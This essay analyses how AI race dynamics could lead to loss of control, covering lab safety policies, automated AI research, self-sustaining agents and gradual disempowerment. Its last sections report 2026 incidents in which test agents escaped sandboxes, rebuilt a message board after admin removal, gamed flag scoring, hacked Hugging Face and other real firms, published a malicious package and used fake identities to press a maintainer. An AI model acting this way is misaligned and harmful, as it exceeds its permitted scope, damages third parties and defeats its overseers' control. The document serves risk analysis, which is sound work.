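*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports results from seven language models that played the same game. None was among the labs' main models in November 2026, and several were small, cheap versions. Two of the researchers had also run the human experiment.

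Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People played unsafe 56% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4-nano, but they responded mostly to what their rival had just done, while no single feature of the race predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well.

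Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often players chose unsafe moves. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it to act as an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it played unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). They suspect this reversal occurred mostly because unsafe moves are faster, so players who choose them often will often be in front. Among people, too, winners had played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its position.

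Instructions affected the models' choices far more than position in the race did. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies ever let AI agents make such choices, the instructions they give may therefore matter more than their place in the race.

It is doubtful that the models fully understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story changed the model's rate of unsafe play from 0% to as much as 33%. Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for the seven models in the comparison, so the percentages for those seven describe responses to particular prompts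 and may not reflect any strategy.

### How labs rewrote their promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was built on conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would have to protect it with stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy also committed Anthropic to stop or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outran its safeguards.

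The company began loosening parts of the policy well before it dropped that commitment. In May 2025 it first put its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, into use. That month it also changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do separately from what it thinks every lab should do. The lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any lab with such a system be required to make a convincing case that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. For its own work at that stage, Anthropic promises to do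 security research, monitor its internal work closely and publish risk reports, but it does not promise to meet that standard.

In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a danger level. Claude models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out calling them safe but did not prove them dangerous.
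- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety in the United States had stalled.
- **Steps no lab can take alone.** The strictest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites.

Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to no longer be bound by its own safety pauses reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

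Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, makes the more careful argument that if one lab paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the commitment because of what rivals might do later. The same fear drives racing, but the decision does not show that any model came out sooner as a result.

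By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI's framework leaves room to lower its requirements depending on how competitors behave. Anthropic's has a clause that can only raise its standards, by committing the company to the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry if it can be confident that the other relevant labs are following them. Both clauses make one lab's safeguards depend on another's, much as players in the experiment matched their rival's last move.

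### Testing times and late reports

Few labs publish the dates of their tests, so written promises are easier to track than testing. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing makes tests worse. The three-day delay is trivial, but a fast-improving model can change a great deal in the longer interval between tests.

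OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. This timing raises a more serious concern, because a model could sabotage research or evade its developers before the outside tests were complete.

Some tests take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic supported one such test, a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work. Trials of this kind compare people who have a model's help with people who do not, and none of the nine companies in the index had run one on the flagship model under review. Fast development would cause this problem even without competition between labs.

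Anthropic's new policy requires a report every three to six months, and the company has kept to that schedule. It published the first with the policy in February 2026 and the second, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The August report lists two danger thresholds that the company had changed since February, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, which makes the two reports harder to compare.

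### Independent grades

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts grade companies on 37 indicators. The July 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework | Preparation for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
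| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Four companies' grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. OpenAI's drop may mean little, since its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, and the index lists its grade as C+ in one place in the text.

Preparation for extreme risks, the category closest to loss of control, is every company's weakest area, and the reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the leading companies' grades from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic had a D, Google DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F. All three grades have risen since, during a year in which the same companies weakened their promises to pause.

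The reviewers base the grades mostly on what companies disclose, so a secretive lab with good safeguards would score badly. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, which reflects its policy views more than its safety practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, also funded Han's research on safety in AI races, so its index and the human experiment are not entirely independent evidence.

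### Safeguards that spread

Competition can also push standards up, if customers, staff or governments expect every lab to match the most careful one. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and says its policy helped start one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some companies have since added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and rivals may have been planning such steps anyway, but the order of events supports it. Anthropic also found that its ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so it could use them without dropping out of the race.

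Five of the nine companies in the index have now published a safety framework. Google DeepMind has expanded its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's now covers risks in more detail. The reviewers found that OpenAI had the broadest range of tests.

Spending would be a more direct measure of effort, but outsiders can seldom see it. The Future of Life Institute could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Anthropic's stated goals give a partial view. By April 2026 the company had started several ambitious security research projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months before its deadline. Because Anthropic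 set these goals and judged its own success, they are better evidence of effort than of safety.

A company that makes a weaker promise does not always act less safely. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Outsiders can rely less on a voluntary pause than on a binding promise, because the company can end the pause at any time.

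### Why conduct alone cannot prove the cause

The four companies that weakened their safety pledges include the leaders. If competition were the cause, one might expect labs that are behind to retreat most, as in the title of the human experiment. But DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Mistral had no framework of their own to weaken, so counting weakened pledges makes the labs that promised most look worst.

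The overall grades fit the theory better, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in both safety and model capability. A lab with a comfortable lead could take more precautions without falling behind. But differences in funding could produce the same ranking without any effect of racing, because a lab with more money could afford both better models and a larger safety team.

Several other things changed along with the competition. Two weeks before Anthropic rewrote its policy, the company had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automated research, a problem that would exist even without rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite says they had pushed for the change for about a year, partly because some of the old requirements were badly designed and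 were distorting the company's safety work.

The law also influences how labs behave. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching deadlines in American and European law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body in December gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. If labs' testing improves next year, it will be hard to tell whether they are copying one another or obeying the government.

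A company's own explanation for retreating on safety is limited evidence. Blaming rivals makes the retreat look forced, so a lab has reason to mention competition even when cost or convenience mattered more. The competitor clauses are better evidence because they bind future decisions. They show that labs want the option of responding to rivals, but not how often labs have used it.

A stronger test would compare releases by the same lab under the same laws, some made when a rival was about to launch a similar model and others when the lab was clearly ahead. If testing were consistently shorter when a rival was close, competition would be the most likely cause. Researchers would need to know when testing of each model began and ended, and what the lab knew at the time about its rivals' plans.

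## How faster development could lead to loss of control

Racing makes loss of control more likely only if haste removes something that would have kept people in charge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. Competitors have less time for alignment work and put less money and staff into it. They keep more secrets, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and they are less able to cooperate on safety research. They also have a motive to loosen restraints, most simply by deploying a model before testing is finished.

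In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares how long it will take to build AI that gets its way whatever people want with how long it will take to learn to control such AI. Most of the people Russell talks to expect the dangerous system to arrive before anyone is ready for it, though they are not a random sample. On this view, racing does harm if it brings the dangerous system forward by more than it brings forward the means of control. OpenAI hopes to avoid that, because an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment.

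People could lose control to AI systems that build their own successors, or to agents that nobody can switch off. People could also lose control by handing AI so much work that they can no longer take it back. Faster development affects each of these risks differently.

### AI systems that build their successors

In automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. Its full form, in which each generation builds a better one with little human help, is called recursive self-improvement. Each model writes training code for the next, produces some of its data and helps test it. If the older model has a flaw that its developers missed, the newer one may inherit it, and the older model can't be relied on to detect it. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors" (quoted in Goldstein,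 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, that uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. By September 2027 its model Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of research progress every week, and the human researchers can barely follow its work. OpenBrain is about two months ahead of a Chinese lab when the researchers find signs that Agent-4 has been interfering with alignment research and intends to make its successor loyal to itself.

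The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, whose successor eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The scenario is not evidence of how likely either ending is, because its authors chose every step. It does show where haste would do damage. The researchers get their warning and understand it, but the company's lead is only two months, and stopping seems too great a sacrifice.

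### How much of the research AI already does

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, the company's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks in October that would take a person roughly two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks estimated at four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

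Doubling the success rate on single tasks raises the success rate on long projects by much more. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, and failures are independent, the chance that an agent completes all five unaided rises from less than 0.1% to about 2%. That is still far too low to leave a project to an agent, but if a person steps in when something fails, the project needs much less of that person's time than it did in March.

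An earlier OpenAI post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gave more detail. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day a human researcher worked, up from less than one before June. Yet over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

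These figures describe tasks and don't directly measure the speed of research. The evaluation organisation METR tried to measure that speed at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, its researchers examined internal test results, data on computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Growth in computing power did not explain the change.

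The estimated acceleration is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times if models from other labs are included. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, which makes them easier for AI than much real research.

Labs improve models by using more computing power and by finding better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers a case where each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers would have to improve methods three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

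Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and a lab then needs more labour to keep up the new pace.

Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's result, but this agreement provides only limited support for either figure. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same calculation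 gives a labour speed-up of 3.2 times before the final adjustment, compared with nine.

### Less time to check, and less to check with

Faster development leaves less time between a model's first appearance and the start of work on its successor. Long trials already finish after more powerful models have appeared, and at double the pace a six-month trial would span what used to be a year of progress. METR's evaluators write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

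Anthropic may have passed its own early warning threshold for automated research without recognising it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders learned of this possibility almost four months later.

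Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. This is direct evidence that rivalry limits outside scrutiny, and it does so on the question where scrutiny matters most. Anthropic was more open than a fully secretive company would be, since it let METR see a good deal of non-public material and publish its main conclusions, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

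Labs can slow down when something goes wrong. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents had broken into outside systems. But restricting a single model may do little to slow overall development. On 7 August OpenAI moved work on its Astra model to more secure facilities, and over the following week the computing power it devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers made up for about 85% of that drop by shifting capacity to other models. The move may still have made the work safer, since it restricted the most capable model.

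Labs might also catch inherited misalignment before it builds up. A lab can test each model with tools that the previous model did not write, and keep older, better understood models as monitors. Whether AI can do the alignment research itself is harder to assess. This would let safety keep pace with capability, but only if people can tell good alignment research from research that merely looks good, and a misaligned model would be producing some of it. OpenAI says it does not know how to reach full, aligned self-improvement safely, but it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

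### How the forecasts moved

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote. They later raised the figure to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would have fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Much of the forecasting concerns when AI will reach the automated coder milestone, the point at which a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

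A simple calculation behind the group's August forecast shows how much the predicted date of an automated coder depends on how quickly AI's speed-up of coding grows. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI makes coding twice as fast, a gain of 1 over unaided work. He estimates that this gain doubles every five months. In the calculation, the automated coder arrives when coding is 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the date is May 2028. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, the rate that Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction, the date is November 2027.

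METR's findings led to the largest revision of the forecasts. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also think companies are not on track to align such a system.

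The revision relies mainly on one assessment of one company, and the forecasters published it quickly, warning of possible errors. Their simpler methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The forecast moved so much within three months that its margin of error should be wide in both directions. The risk of losing control, however, depends less on the exact year than on whether labs automate their research before they can check the results.

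### Would the acceleration last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2025) doubts that self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Rendall and colleagues count the paper among what may be the strongest cases against such an explosion. It would require growth that keeps accelerating for a long time, and Thorstad sees several obstacles. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping up the steady doubling in the density of computer chips came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One slow step can also hold up the whole process, however fast the others become. And exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess programs.

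OpenAI accepts part of this. In its September post, it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and computing power to be another limit. The AI Futures Project's model likewise assumes that each tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of points to a general index of AI ability. The forecasts therefore already include steady gains from exponential inputs, and METR found that the gains themselves have become about twice as fast. Cotra's estimate also accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

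Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This weakens the claim that limits will soon slow progress. But it does not establish the long run of accelerating growth that an explosion needs, because the record covers only a year at one company and a slow step may become visible only once the others have sped up. Thorstad's argument therefore remains a good reason to doubt Cotra's most dramatic extrapolation, in which superintelligence arrives within a year.

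Thorstad's obstacles to an intelligence explosion, if they are real, would limit how powerful an unchecked system could become before somebody noticed. They offer less reassurance about control, because people could lose the ability to check AI research well before any explosion. Even a pace that doubled once and then stayed level would halve the time available for each generation of models.

### Agents that pay their own way

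Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a different danger in a personal essay in September 2026. Ball imagines "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Ball compares them to autonomous digital corporations, or even societies, and thinks a genuine loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act".

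To survive and spread on its own, an AI agent would need a copy of a capable model that its maker cannot switch off, or an account that nobody closes. It would then have to earn more than its computing costs and find companies willing to take its money. If it earned twice what it costs to run, it could pay for a second copy, and the number could keep growing until the copies competed for the same customers or somebody cut them off.

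An AI that tried to copy itself and avoid being shut down would currently struggle most to get enough computing power. The largest models run on specialised chips in data centres, so a copy could hardly hide on home computers as a virus does, and the owner of the chips could turn it off. An agent that works through a lab's own service is even easier to stop, because the lab can cut it off. The maker can't do that with a stolen or open-weight model, so computing firms, banks and police in many countries would have to stop it.

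Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could get around all this by persuading people to leave it running, or by copying itself across the internet. That may well be true of an AI far cleverer than any person, but the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. Ball's agents would need much less ability, perhaps no more than running a small online business while keeping ahead of complaints. So they could appear earlier, and people would have a better chance of stopping them.

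Alignment work is only a partial defence, because a person could deliberately set up a self-supporting agent using a model that does exactly what it is told. The greater danger from haste is early release. A lab in a hurry may publish a model before testing whether it can support itself, and if the weights are open, the lab cannot withdraw them. Once a leading lab's model first has this ability, banks and computing firms can prepare only until open-weight models catch up. A faster race can end that period before they have started.

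Labs that do not cooperate also fail to learn from each other's incidents. If one company finds an agent opening accounts under false names, the others need to know what to look for. Ball told Axios that OpenAI was not the only lab without a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, although OpenAI was working on one.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known general case against this kind of fear. In their view, people control an AI system by building safeguards around it. An operator can give a program only the permissions it needs, log what it does, require approval for risky steps and install automatic cut-offs, much as engineers already do for other software. Defenders can also use AI.

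This argument is persuasive when an agent's owner has good reason to limit it, as a bank would. It is less persuasive when an agent has no owner, or has one who wants it to act without limits, because the rest of society then has to limit it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves put much weight on making society resilient, but resilience takes time to build, and faster development leaves less time to build it.

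### Handing over work until nobody can take it back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control gradually. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore press their interests by withholding work, money or support, even where their formal rights are weak.

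If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which have less reason to listen to their citizens because they do not need their taxes. People might still vote and own shares, but AI systems would increasingly supply the information they act on and carry out their decisions. The changes also reinforce one another. A company that relies on AI grows richer and lobbies for rules that favour wider use of AI, and a government that relies on AI has fewer officials able to judge those rules.

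Competition drives each step, and it extends well beyond the labs. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that does not, and a country that holds back may fall behind its neighbours. Racing labs add to this pressure by making capable AI cheaper sooner, before schools, courts and tax systems have adapted.

Alignment helps little. Even if every AI system faithfully obeyed the company or ministry that runs it, people as a whole could still lose influence, because nobody asked the systems to preserve it. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that governments that use AI to accumulate power will tend to gain influence over those that do not, which could end in catastrophe even with aligned systems.

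A change at OpenAI is a small example of how a handover to AI begins. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with faulty experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This did no harm, and the team could restart them now. Restarting would be harder after a few years without practice, or once the people who knew the systems had left. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same process across an entire economy.

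Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest on the pace of adoption. They distinguish inventing a new AI method from building useful products and from getting organisations to adopt them. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, law and caution slow adoption further. If AI spreads that slowly, societies will have time to notice what they are giving up and to keep what they value.

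Adoption has been fast at the AI labs. At OpenAI, agents went from doing less work than the human researchers to doing about three times as much within one summer. But AI researchers are the easiest users to convert, since they build the tools, work entirely on computers and don't answer to a regulator for most of what they do. A hospital or a tax office will move more slowly. Adoption will probably be very uneven, with software, finance and AI research handing over work first. In those fields, decisions are fast and outsiders see little.

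The claim that people could never reverse the process is the weakest part of the argument. Governments have taken back powers and industries before, and a population that still controls its laws and armed forces could order companies to put people back in charge. This would be expensive, and more so as people came to depend more on AI. The decline Kulveit and colleagues describe would become permanent only if people lost both the means to enforce such an order and the skills to carry it out. A gradual decline also gives more warnings than the other two dangers, but that is a reason for hope only if someone is willing to act on them despite the expense.

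### Spending a lead on safety

In a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of misalignment is a reason to race. If the United States is far enough ahead, he argued, it can slow down at the critical moment and put extra work into alignment. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could then also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength, but if it were level with its rival, neither country would dare to pause.

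In some of the formal models, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions, or even slows down voluntarily. The *AI 2027* ending in which humanity survives also depends on the leader using its lead well. A lead can therefore make development safer, but people disagree about whether racing produces the right kind of lead and whether the leader would use it for safety.

The lead Aschenbrenner had in mind is the United States' lead over China, but each lab decides for itself whether to slow down. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average, but no American lab is nearly that far ahead of its American rivals. If Anthropic stopped for six months to work on alignment, OpenAI and Google would pass it long before a Chinese lab did. To use the national lead for alignment work, all the leading American labs would have to slow down together, which requires a common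 domestic rule.

A lead also shrinks when the follower's research speeds up. The follower would need seven months to catch up at its usual pace, but only three and a half if it began to automate its own research and moved twice as fast. Theft could close the gap sooner. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, if an American lab built one soon. Racing can also shrink the lead by prompting the other side to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue.

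Rendall and colleagues object mainly to the politics of Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that the United States can reach superintelligence without provoking a war and then get China to accept its terms. The plan also assumes that Washington would care enough about safety to spend the time gained on it. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in an administration that seeks global dominance in AI. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home as well as hold off one abroad. Their doubt about the administration is a weaker objection than the others, because an administration can change its mind or be voted out. Still, since the plan depends on a careful leader, Aschenbrenner should explain what would make the leader careful.

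Even if a careful leader paused briefly, the pause would not solve alignment if nobody knew how to use the time. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

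A short pause can still give a lab time to improve its safeguards. During its two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI strengthened the environments in which it trains models, tested them against attack and extended its monitoring. Such measures take weeks rather than years, and they make people more likely to notice and contain a misaligned system. A small lead can therefore help a lab keep control of the next model, even if it doesn't give the lab enough time to solve alignment.

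Rendall and colleagues would rather gain time by sharing safety methods than by getting ahead in the race. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. They cite the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because those devices did not make the weapons more powerful, while many alignment methods also make a model more useful. Anthropic's redactions show that evidence about danger can also help others develop AI faster.

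## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents under test at several labs and a government institute attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with the tests. Most were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The testers had switched off the filters that block hacking in public versions of the models to measure the models' full ability.

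### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI had included some impossible tasks by mistake. The agents shared an internal service for downloading software. This service had undiscovered security flaws and let the agents see traces of one another's work.

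The agents turned this service into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag, so they organised projects to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. They took over parts of the company's production systems, copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

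Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents and reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation that uncovered the link to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI stopped the tests and later paused some of its development.

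OpenAI had several earlier chances to prevent the attack. Agents had been leaving each other messages through the same service since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' heavy use brought the service down on 4 July. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and blocked the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day.

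### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in records that its first search had missed. A much wider search found no others as serious.

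All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

| Model | What else went wrong | What the model did | How it ended | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside system and collected passwords | The model used up its computing allowance | It read one person's private information and changed the system's settings |
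| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Attacked the real company in four separate runs | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding | It downloaded user records and probably deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name in PyPI, a public library of Python software | The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package | Fifteen outside systems installed the first package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after it appeared, and the model entered a security company's database |
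| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's system | The model recognised that the company was real and stopped | It downloaded files and installed a remote-control program |

Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had noticed anything. The January break-in remained undiscovered for about seven months.

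### The British test, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools.

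In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour and have found no resulting harm.

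Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported the Google case in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

All of these cases are deviations, the mildest of the three degrees of loss of control, if judged by the harm reported. OpenAI's case comes closest to the next degree because agents regained administrator control after staff had removed it, but staff stopped the tests within about a day of the July alert. The testers deserve only part of the credit for how little damage was done, because Hugging Face, PyPI and a suspicious maintainer each stopped something the testers had not yet noticed.

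### Error, recklessness or misaligned goals

In its July report, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models mistook real systems for part of a simulation because they had been told they were offline. In September, after closer study, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and described two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

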